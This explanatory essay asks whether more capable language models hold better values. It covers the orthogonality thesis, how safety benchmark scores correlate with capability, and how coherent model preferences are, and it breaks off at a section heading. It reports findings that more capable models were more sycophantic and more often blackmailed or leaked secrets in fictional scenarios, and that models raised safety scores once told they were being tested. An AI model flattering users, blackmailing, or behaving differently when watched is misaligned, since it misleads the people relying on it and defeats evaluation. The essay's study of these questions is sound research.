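# Do more capable language models have better values? The evidence on capability, coherence and convergence

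## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers grade these models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning through mathematics problems, science questions or programming exercises. A model's general capability is what it can do across such tests, regardless of what it is inclined to do. Other benchmarks test qualities closer to good character, such as telling right acts from wrong ones or declining to repeat a popular falsehood. Models with more general capability tend to score higher on many of these too. This pattern bears on the old philosophical question of whether better reasoning brings better ends, where an end is something an agent pursues for its own sake.

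The philosopher Leonard Dung sets out a simple case for answering yes in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), before arguing that a superintelligence could still have bad goals. The case is that a smarter person should, other things being equal, reason better and know more, including about morality. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century became supporters of Nazi Germany. Such evidence is hard to interpret. Many of those scientists, for example, were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues, and so had reasons to oppose the regime that had nothing to do with their skill in reasoning. A third factor like this, which makes two things go together although neither causes the other, is called a confound.

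With machines, people often take the link for granted. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an "unspoken assumption" that better performance would bring greater safety. The assumption is appealing partly because it treats as one thing four things that don't always occur together. Suppose that a company uses a language model to sell insurance. The model may know that misleading a customer is wrong, in the sense that it gives the right answer on an ethics test. It may also state a preference by choosing, from two described outcomes, the one in which the customer learns the truth and the sale falls through. A preference that researchers infer from such answers is an elicited preference. The model's propensity is what it tends to do, as opposed to what it knows or is able to do, when a real customer asks about a gap in the cover. Finally, the model may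 or may not have a good end, which here means giving weight to the customer's interests for their own sake, even when nobody checks. A multiple-choice ethics test measures the model's knowledge and perhaps its stated preference, but assessing its propensity and ends takes further evidence.

### What could exist and what people build

The best-known reason for doubting the link is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", arguing that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. An extremely intelligent artificial agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality,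 which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Anyone who counts good judgement about ends as part of intelligence will reject the thesis, but only because they are using the word differently.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals), supports this claim with a thought experiment. Suppose rich aliens promised a human a million dollars for every paperclip. She would face no special intellectual difficulty. She would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and which plans would produce a great many. Both are questions of fact. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer them just as well, so having a strange goal need not make an agent less intelligent.

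Bostrom adds some caveats to the thesis. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis can draw support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, no amount of learning about morality would by itself make an agent want to be moral. But Bostrom's case does not depend on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

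All of this concerns what could exist. In a footnote, Bostrom says his claim is about logical possibility, and denies that it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal one liked. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* likewise defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, as long as the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Even the "strong form" of the thesis in Arbital is about possible designs. It adds that an agent with an odd goal need not be more twisted or complicated than the goal requires.

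People often use the same name for a much stronger claim of independence, that capability and goals are unrelated in the systems people actually build, so knowing how capable a system is gives no information about what it pursues. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers mistake the claim about possibility for the claim about independence, partly because many take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". The post reports two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are too small to establish how common either reading is, and a reader's comment may have swayed the second poll, but the results suggest that the name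 is a poor guide to what the thesis means.

Evidence from language models bears on the two claims differently. If every existing capable model behaved well and every weak one behaved badly, the independence claim would be false. The possibility claim could still be true, because existing models are a small sample of possible designs and the people who made them had similar purposes. A single highly capable system with terrible goals would show that the combination is possible, but not whether such systems are rare.

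There are reasons to doubt independence before looking at any data. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that most developers want systems with human-compatible goals. If such goals are about as easy to produce as any others, most systems will have them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that a model that learns from human writing absorbs the writers' values along with their facts, because the process that selects its answers favours those that are both correct and morally acceptable. The paper concludes that orthogonality "does not apply to LLMs". This is a serious argument against independence, but it concerns what human text produces by default, and Bostrom's thesis requires only that exceptions be possible.

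*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends the opposite conclusion, that intelligence and wisdom are separate properties. As evidence, it cites faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which have persisted as models became much more capable. Their persistence shows that greater capability has not made models fully wise, but the two properties could still be related, since a fault can become rarer without disappearing.

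Capability and goals could be related without making humanity any safer. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay, argues that competition favours agents whose goals lead them to expand their own intelligence and keep their options open. If agents do drift that way, the essay expects them to end up with neither human morality nor a goal like making paperclips.

### The unity thesis, normative and predictive

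Those who think that better reasoning improves an agent's ends usually have in mind some version of the unity thesis, the claim that reasoning well about facts and reasoning well about ends are one competence, so that excellence in the first extends to the second. The thesis can be about what counts as good reasoning or about what good reasoners will be like, and these two claims should be kept separate.

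The normative form of the unity thesis is that an agent with bad ends is reasoning badly. Derek Parfit's case of Future-Tuesday-Indifference, which Bostrom discusses, illustrates the idea. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except for those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that and claims only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he might plan the rest of his week flawlessly. One can therefore accept both the orthogonality thesis and the normative unity thesis.

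Not everyone accepts the normative form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes the view that practical rationality consists only of taking suitable means to one's ends. If so, choosing a terrible end is not in itself a failure of reasoning, though it may be another kind of failure.

The predictive form is that better reasoners will have better ends. Dung reports a proposal by Peter Railton that would support it. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may have a common origin, and he cites, among other things, cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, systems with high general intelligence would acquire moral abilities by default, and it would be hard to remove those abilities without damaging their other ones. This is strictly compatible with the orthogonality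 thesis, as Dung observes, because "very likely" falls short of "necessarily", but it is not compatible with independence.

Only the predictive form forecasts a correlation between capability and good values. If the most capable models all had bad values, a defender of the normative form could reply that they reason badly about ends, even if they excel at mathematics, and the data would not contradict her. To predict a correlation, she would also have to assume that the skills measured by capability benchmarks bring skill at judging ends, and that an agent that judges its end to be bad will be moved to give it up.

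Dung attacks the second premise. A system whose only final goal is to make paperclips might give excellent answers about what it ought to do and write good ethics papers. It would still have no motive to revise its goal, because doing so would mean fewer paperclips. The reply is convincing for an agent with a single fixed goal, but it is less clear how far it applies to language models. Dung acknowledges that it is harder to say what would count as a system's final goal outside reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify.

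### A consistent agent with a terrible aim

Some of the evidence about language models concerns whether their preferences are coherent, meaning that they fit together, so we need to know how much coherence matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) adapts an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Jo intends to murder Jay as violently as she can, and she thinks a cleaver would be the most violent means. If she still doesn't intend to use a cleaver, something has gone wrong in her thinking, and we can see this without holding any view about murder.

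Now suppose that Jo notices the problem and fetches the cleaver. Her intentions and beliefs now fit together, which makes her structurally rational, whatever their content. She still lacks substantive rationality, which consists in having the attitudes, including the ends, that one's reasons support. Her new consistency does not make the murder reasonable. If it did, people could give themselves strong reasons for atrocities simply by deciding to commit them, which is the result that Darwall wanted to avoid.

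Structural rationality is relatively easy to test for. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has circular preferences, and an observer can detect this without knowing what A, B and C are. Because the test doesn't depend on what the options are, it is limited in what it can show about a person's ends.

Philosophers disagree about how deep the distinction goes. Fogal and Worsnip defend a deep distinction in *Which Reasons?*. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think the two kinds of rationality are the same, because responding properly to one's evidence is a way of having coherent mental states. This is coherence in a very broad sense, and checking for circular preferences tests only a small part of it. Still others think attitudes are structurally irrational when their combination guarantees that at least one of them lacks adequate support. Even if this is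 correct, we can infer only that an incoherent agent has a fault somewhere, not that a coherent agent has good ends, as the example of Jo and her cleaver shows.

### How developers make the models and researchers compare them

Developers train language models in two broad stages. The first produces a base model, which learns only to predict the text in an enormous collection of human writing. A base model has no fixed character. It may answer a question or follow it with more questions, as an exam paper would, and it will continue a villain's speech in the villain's voice.

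Post-training is the training that turns a base model into an assistant with a particular character. Developers show the model examples of good replies, have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust it to produce more of what the raters favour. They may also reward it for solving problems whose solutions a program can check. Post-training can therefore change what a model can do as well as how it tends to behave. A company with the resources to train a very capable model can usually also afford careful post-training, so post-training is an obvious possible confound.

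Researchers often use a rank correlation to measure whether more capable models also tend to be safer. They rank the models by capability and by score on a safety test, then calculate how closely the two orders agree. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other; a value near 0 means that neither order helps much in predicting the other. For Spearman's version, with n models and no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If there are five models, and the top two and the bottom two trade places in the safety ranking, four models have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Because the correlation depends only on order, it would still be 0.8 if all five models were dangerous and some were slightly less dangerous than others.

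### The findings and their rival explanations

Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, a pattern that *Safetywashing* (2024) set out to measure. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that coherence, the degree to which a model's preferences fit together, grows with capability. There are also reports of convergence, meaning that different models' preferences become more alike as capability rises. If the predictive unity thesis is right, one might expect all of this, because better reasoners would see more clearly what is worth wanting, and so would have better and more orderly preferences that increasingly agreed.

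Other explanations do not involve insight. Models that learn from much the same human text may pick up much the same values, and the more capable ones may simply reproduce those values more accurately. Companies may post-train their models towards similar ideals of the helpful assistant and put the most effort into their most capable models. A safety benchmark may largely test knowledge or reading comprehension, in which case a more capable model would score higher even if its propensities were no different.

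Measurement noise could also partly explain why coherence and agreement rise with capability. A weak model that misunderstands the question answers partly at random, so its choices will sometimes form cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and won't closely match other models' choices. As comprehension improves, the answers become less random, and both coherence and agreement rise even if the underlying preferences stay the same.

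These explanations can all be partly true, and a correlation across finished models cannot separate them. A dissociation between capability and values, where one changes while the other stays the same, would be more informative. If a little extra training could reverse a model's values and leave its reasoning intact, it would be hard to argue that values and reasoning are a single competence.

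## How far safety benchmark scores follow general capability

The best-known evidence that safety scores rise with capability comes from *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and eleven colleagues. The researchers worried that a company could train a larger model, see its score on a safety benchmark rise merely because larger models are better at answering questions, and advertise the model as safer without having done any work on safety. To find out which benchmarks allow this, they compared safety scores with capability across 26 chat models, which have been through post-training, and separately across 27 base models.

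### From a table of scores to one number

The researchers first needed a single number for how capable each model is. They took twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects), GSM8K (school math word problems) and MedQA (medical questions), and put the results in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise, a benchmark with scores from 5 to 90 would have counted for much more than one with scores from 60 to 80.

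The next step was principal component analysis, a standard way of condensing a table. The analyst gives each benchmark a weight, choosing the weights (whose squares must sum to 1) that spread the models' weighted totals out as far as possible. These weights make up the first principal component, PC₁, and a model's weighted total is its capabilities score:

capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

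The first component accounts for 70.8% of the variance in benchmark scores among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so a model that does well at school mathematics will usually do well on medical questions too. Chat models' scores on this component range from −7.56, for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the group average, so a score shows only how a model compares with the others.

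Finally, the researchers reversed safety scores where necessary, so that a higher number always meant a safer model, and calculated a rank correlation across the models:

capabilities correlation = Spearman's ρ (capabilities score, safety score)

The result is reported as a percentage, so a capabilities correlation of 80% is a ρ of 0.8. It does not mean that capability accounts for 80% of the safety score.

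In an invented example of the procedure, five models take two capability benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in science, and two safety tests. The first safety test consists of ethics questions, and the second measures how often a model keeps to the right answer when the user favours a wrong one.

| Model | Maths | Science | Capabilities score | Ethics test | Sticks to right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
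| A | 20 | 50 | −1.5 | 40 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.5 | 55 | 65 |
| C | 40 | 40 | −1.0 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 1.0 | 75 | 40 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 2.0 | 80 | 45 |

The maths scores average 40 and have a standard deviation of about 14.1, so E's score of 60 becomes 1.41 after rescaling. Its science score also becomes 1.41. When two benchmarks correlate positively, their weights are always equal, at 1/√2 or about 0.71 each. E's capabilities score is therefore 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 1.41, which comes to 2. The capabilities score captures 85% of the variance in the two benchmarks.

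In order of capability, the models are E, D, B, C, A. On the ethics test only B and C swap places, so Σd² is 2 and the capabilities correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. On the other safety test the order is A, B, C, E, D, so Σd² is 36 and the correlation is 1 − 216/120, or −80%. The more capable models in this group know more about ethics but also give in to the user more often.

To check whether the results depended on the choice of the twelve benchmarks, the researchers replaced the capabilities score with an estimate of the computing power used to train each model, which they could obtain for 21 of the 26 chat models. The strongest correlations changed little. Among base models, computing power and the capabilities score put the models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 96.5%.

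### Which scores rise and which fall

The results in *Safetywashing* vary widely between benchmarks. The table shows a selection, and a positive figure means that the more capable models did better on safety.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Rejecting popular misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
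| MT-Bench | Giving good replies in conversation, as another model judges them | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% | 14.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding common American stereotypes | 28.5% | −31.6% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes when the facts are missing | −37.3% | 30.8% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Withstanding prompts meant to extract harmful help | −31.4% | −79.2% |
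| MACHIAVELLI | Doing little harm in text adventure games | −49.9% | −48.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% | −88.4% to −92.5% |

The 82.2% correlation between ETHICS and the capabilities score is higher than the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which is 67.5% among chat models. The researchers also mention that mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. An even more direct comparison, from the paper's appendix, is with MMLU, which correlates with the capabilities score at 83.2%. MMLU is one of the twelve benchmarks that make up the score, yet ETHICS, which is not included, follows it almost as closely.

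The paper calls any correlation under 40% low. This suits its purpose, since a company can't pass off a gain in capability as a gain in safety if the safety score doesn't rise with capability. But "low" can mislead someone who wants to know whether more capable models behave better. At one point the paper describes the correlations for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI as low, although the one for sycophancy is −66.8%, about as far from zero as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. This means that more capable models were fairly consistently more sycophantic.

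The MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models, so the correlation of −49.9% describes a trend among small differences. The bias correlations also call for caution, because two of the three in the table change sign between base and chat models, and all the correlations for chat models are modest.

The jailbreak results differ even more between chat and base models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusal to give harmful help, and the safety score is the proportion of attacks that fail. The paper reports that its analysis generally changes little when base models replace chat models, but here the correlation between capability and safety score goes from −31.4% for chat models to −79.2% for base models. Base models are not trained to refuse, so their scores probably depend mostly on whether they are competent enough to produce what the attacker wants. Developers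 train chat models to refuse, with varying success, which weakens the connection with capability.

### Moral knowledge and propensity

The most relevant result for the question of values is that more capable models scored better on ETHICS but worse on the two tests of behaviour below it in the table. ETHICS tests moral knowledge, meaning whether a model can recognise the moral considerations in an everyday situation. The other two tests measure propensity, at least within the setting of the test. MACHIAVELLI has the model play a character in a choose-your-own-adventure game and records how much power it seeks and how much harm it does. The sycophancy test gives the model the user's opinion and checks whether the model agrees with it.

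WMDP, like ETHICS, tests knowledge, so more capable models could get lower safety scores on it without having worse values. It consists of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity whose answers could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. *Safetywashing* counts wrong answers as safe, so even a benevolent virologist would get a low safety score. Knowledge raises the safety score on ETHICS and lowers it on WMDP, so the correlations of 82.2% for ETHICS and about −85% for WMDP could both arise because more capable models know more.

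The researchers suggest that knowledge, but not good conduct, rises with capability, but they add that untested distinctions of this sort "should never be relied upon or taken seriously". They say this because they find that plausible arguments are poor at predicting how safety benchmark scores correlate with capability. Throughout the paper they list such arguments for and against treating some area of safety as separate from capability, including the argument that smarter AI systems will be more moral.

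One of the study's examples is robustness, the ability to cope with inputs designed to cause mistakes. Its correlation with general capability depends on the benchmark. Scores on ANLI, a benchmark of sentences chosen to fool earlier models, have an 81.5% correlation with the capabilities score, while all three kinds of jailbreak in the study give negative correlations. This difference does not seem to be explained by the argument that robustness is separate from capability because performing well on average is different from performing well against an adversary, since that argument seems to apply equally to misleading reading-comprehension questions and to jailbreaks.

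Some of the study's results don't fit the distinction between knowledge and propensity. The part of ETHICS on deontology (duties and the excuses for not fulfilling them) has a correlation with capability of only 38.8% for chat models, which counts as low. RuLES tests behaviour, by checking whether a model obeys simple rules, but its easiest version has a correlation of 41.6%. The figure drops to 16.1% when a user tries to trick the model into breaking the rules. A model has to understand a rule to follow it, so a test of propensity can also test comprehension, especially when nothing in the test pushes the model to misbehave.

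Still, the distinction helps clarify what a result would show if it were reliable. A high score on ETHICS is evidence that a model knows what people consider right. We don't need a theory that reasoning and ends are unified to explain why models that know more about medicine and law also know more about what people consider right.

### How accuracy gets into a safety score

Sometimes a safety benchmark's scores follow capability because of the scoring rule rather than the subject of the questions. *Safetywashing* shows this with calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to distrust a model's answers.

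Researchers commonly measure it in two ways. Let c be the model's confidence in its answer, and a(c) the proportion of answers given with that confidence that turn out to be right. The root-mean-square calibration error looks only at the gap between the two:

calibration error = √E[(a(c) − c)²]

where E is the average over the model's answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It breaks down into two parts:

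Brier score = E[(a(c) − c)²] + E[a(c)(1 − a(c))]

The Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is the square of the calibration error. The second, called refinement, gets smaller as a model approaches perfect accuracy, whatever its calibration.

Two perfectly calibrated models can have different Brier scores. If one is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and the other is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both have a calibration error of zero. But the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second has one of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Since lower is better, anyone who used the Brier score to compare their calibration would wrongly conclude that the first was better calibrated, when it only answers more questions correctly.

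The real data show the same pattern. The researchers reversed both measures so that higher was better, then compared them with accuracy on MMLU rather than with the capabilities score. Among chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for calibration error. The figure for calibration error depends somewhat on the questions. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, it rises to 47.9%, above the researchers' own threshold for a low correlation. Even so, the choice of formula affects the correlation far more than the choice of questions.

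TruthfulQA has a similar problem. The 81.2% correlation is for the multiple-choice version, in which the model picks the true answer from a list. The researchers also had models write their own answers, which another model judged. For chat models, the correlation was 32.8% when answers were scored only for truth, and 72.9% when the score also rewarded informative answers. A model that knows little can still be truthful by answering "I have no comment", but it needs knowledge to be both truthful and informative.

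The bias test BBQ has two kinds of question. In the ambiguous kind, the text doesn't give the answer, and a biased model will answer with a stereotype. In the other kind, the text contains the answer, and the model only has to read it correctly. Scores on this second kind have a 76.8% correlation with general capability. BBQ includes these questions for comparison, but according to *Safetywashing*, prominent developers still report the results as evidence of safety.

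Later work with newer models supports this criticism. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models similarly. They found that BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a commercial model.

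### What a high correlation entitles us to conclude

About half of the benchmarks in *Safetywashing* correlated strongly with general capability. The paper argues that these benchmarks probably measure capability rather than a distinct safety property, and it recommends that designers of safety tests report how strongly their tests correlate with capability.

The correlation alone doesn't show that safety benchmarks just measure capability. Richer countries tend to have longer life expectancy, but life expectancy isn't just a measure of income, because health is a separate thing that money helps to produce. Someone who believes that intelligence produces good values could likewise argue that safety scores rise with capability because more capable models really are safer. The researchers allow for this. They say that if a benchmark captures a desirable property and correlates highly with capability,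 the property will probably improve as models do, and safety researchers should work on something else.

How to interpret a safety benchmark's correlation with capability depends on what the model has to do in the test. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that researchers use in experiments on supervising very capable AI systems, correlates with the capabilities score at 77.7% because it is a science exam, so there is very strong reason to distrust it as a measure of safety. Multiple-choice questions about ethics or misconceptions also resemble exams, and a model could answer them well without caring about anyone. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that capability improves values, though it doesn't refute that claim.

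An improving score also does not mean that the overall danger is falling. As one of the paper's headings puts it, "Increasing capabilities does not improve safety." A more capable model may be more truthful and also more useful to a terrorist. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) consider the severity of possible harms. They note that people may reasonably judge GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-2, a far weaker model from the same company, because only GPT-5 could help to design weapons.

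A review of 210 safety benchmarks found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail, and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. If one model gives harmful answers to ten requests in a hundred, all of them useless to a criminal, and another gives two harmful answers that contain working instructions for a weapon, a pass rate makes the second model look five times safer.

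*Safetywashing* also draws on a limited set of chat models. All 26 are open models from 2024 or earlier, and eight belong to one family, Qwen 1.5, so they are hardly independent. When the researchers scored GPT-4o separately on most of the capability benchmarks, it was clearly ahead of every model in the main study. Correlations among weaker models may not hold among stronger ones, particularly where companies have since trained their models to reduce a fault such as sycophancy.

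### Later studies with newer models

A correlation between capability and "safety" assumes that safety is one thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with two co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with a method that exam designers use. They collected answers from 192 chat models to the questions in eight safety benchmarks. For each benchmark they assumed that model m gives the safe answer to question j with probability

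P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

Here θₘ is the model's ability on that benchmark. For most of the eight benchmarks, this means its readiness to refuse harmful requests. The difficulty bⱼ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering safely, and the discrimination aⱼ determines how sharply that chance changes around that point. A question that nearly every model answers safely does little to distinguish them.

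Each model now had eight abilities, one for each benchmark. Using the 134 models with complete scores, the researchers looked for a smaller number of factors that would explain the correlations among the eight. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly, whereas three explained 77%. The researchers named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The researchers are not certain that there are three factors, since one of their statistical criteria favoured two, but they are confident that one is not enough. Capability looks much more like a single quantity, judging by the 70.8% in *Safetywashing*, although the two methods differ too much to compare exactly.

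Some safety benchmarks are negatively correlated with each other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and the abilities they measure correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and its correlations with the other two lie between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can therefore score higher on the first two and lower on the third by refusing more requests of every kind, which would be hard to describe as an improvement in its values.

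A few sentences of instruction can also raise models' safety scores without teaching them anything about right and wrong. As part of a test for detecting dishonest results, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This raised the models' estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 units. For a question with a discrimination of 1, an increase of that size raises a 50% chance of refusing to about 84%.

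Desai and colleagues reached a compatible result with a larger collection of benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Among capability benchmarks, by contrast, reasoning tests often agreed with knowledge tests as strongly as with other reasoning tests. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more than benchmarks on the same subject. Scores on a safety test could therefore follow capability partly because the test has a similar format to a capability test.

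Another difficulty is that incompetence can make a model look either dangerous or safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) gave four small models extra training on harmless material and then tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Some models that had been trained to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter answered the unsafe requests the same way. Llama Guard, a model that developers use to detect harmful content, classified many of these replies as unsafe. A single letter can't help anyone carry out a harmful request, so these classifications reflected a lack of capability rather than a lack of safety. If the same error affects comparisons between weak and strong models, it will produce a spurious positive capabilities correlation.

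AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that carry out tasks with software tools, has the opposite bias. It scores how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a model that tries to commit fraud and fails counts as safe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a study of four such benchmarks, which they ran on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by combining MMLU and GPQA scores.

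The results again depend heavily on the scoring rule. In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and decides whether each is safe or unsafe. The correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when the score was the model's average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when it was the proportion of safe records the model correctly recognised. On the benchmark's official score, a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models.

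Wang and colleagues also compared capability with behaviour in fictional scenarios where a model has the opportunity to blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among the original 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding such behaviour, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. The correlation was −0.16 across an enlarged group of 40, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the change may not be real. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 when the group grew. The researchers were already cautious about small groups because an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks had disappeared in a larger one. The correlation between the benchmarks was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

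Two further results suggest that capability is a poor predictor of recent models' propensity for unsafe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents tend towards dangerous behaviour, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared ten models in ten languages. Across the hundred combinations, higher accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU went with fewer successful attacks, at a correlation of −0.47. Removing the average differences between models and between languages left a correlation of −0.03, so a model was no harder to attack in the languages it handled unusually well. This does not explain why some models were both more accurate and safer overall.

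A model's safety score may depend partly on which company developed it. When Wang and colleagues compared models from the same company within their enlarged group, the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged close to zero. Models from different companies often had similar capability but quite different safety scores. After adjustment for capability, differences between companies accounted for roughly a third of the variation in model rankings on the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and more than half on resistance to jailbreaks.

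## Whether larger models have more coherent preferences

Every safety benchmark depends on someone's judgement about which answers are safe. Researchers can avoid that judgement by testing only whether a model's preferences are consistent with each other. The best-known attempt is *Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and ten colleagues. The researchers found that larger models had more coherent preferences, and concluded from this that these models have acquired value systems rather than unconnected opinions.

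### Completeness, transitivity and expected utility

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, it prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences, because indifference satisfies completeness. Preferences are incomplete only where an agent has no settled attitude. For example, someone choosing between law and music may find neither career better without regarding them as equally good. One sign of this is that a small improvement, such as an extra £100 a year for lawyers, doesn't help her decide. If she regarded the two careers as equally good, the extra money would make her prefer law.

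An agent with complete and transitive preferences can rank any finite list of outcomes. We can then give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 10, 1,000 describe the same ranking.

The sizes of the numbers begin to matter when the agent has to choose between gambles, which decision theorists call lotteries. Preferences have the expected-utility property if, for every lottery L,

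U(L) = E[U(o)]

where E is the average over the lottery's possible outcomes o, weighted by their probabilities. If an agent gives $100 a utility of 10 and $0 a utility of 0, it must give a fair coin toss between them a utility of 5.

### From one-letter answers to utilities

The researchers drew up a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". They gave pairs of these outcomes to 23 models, 18 open and five proprietary, and asked which one the model would prefer. They told the models to reply with only "A" or "B", with no option for a tie. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

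A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, so asking about every pair would be expensive. The researchers therefore used a program that chose pairs in rounds. After each round, it estimated the outcomes' utilities from the answers so far, then picked new pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few questions.

To turn the answers into utilities, *Utility Engineering* uses a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), and that the agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the two utilities vary independently, the probability of choosing x over y is

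P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose that the mean for x is one unit higher than the mean for y, and that both variances are 1. The probability is then Φ(1/√2), or about 0.76, so the agent chooses x roughly three times out of four. If the means were equal the probability would be 0.5, and if they were two units apart it would be about 0.92.

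The researchers find the means and variances that best reproduce the recorded answers. They then test these utilities on pairs left out of the fitting, measuring the share of pairs in which the model usually chose the outcome with the higher mean. This measures coherence because no set of numbers can reproduce preferences that are full of cycles.

### What changes as models grow

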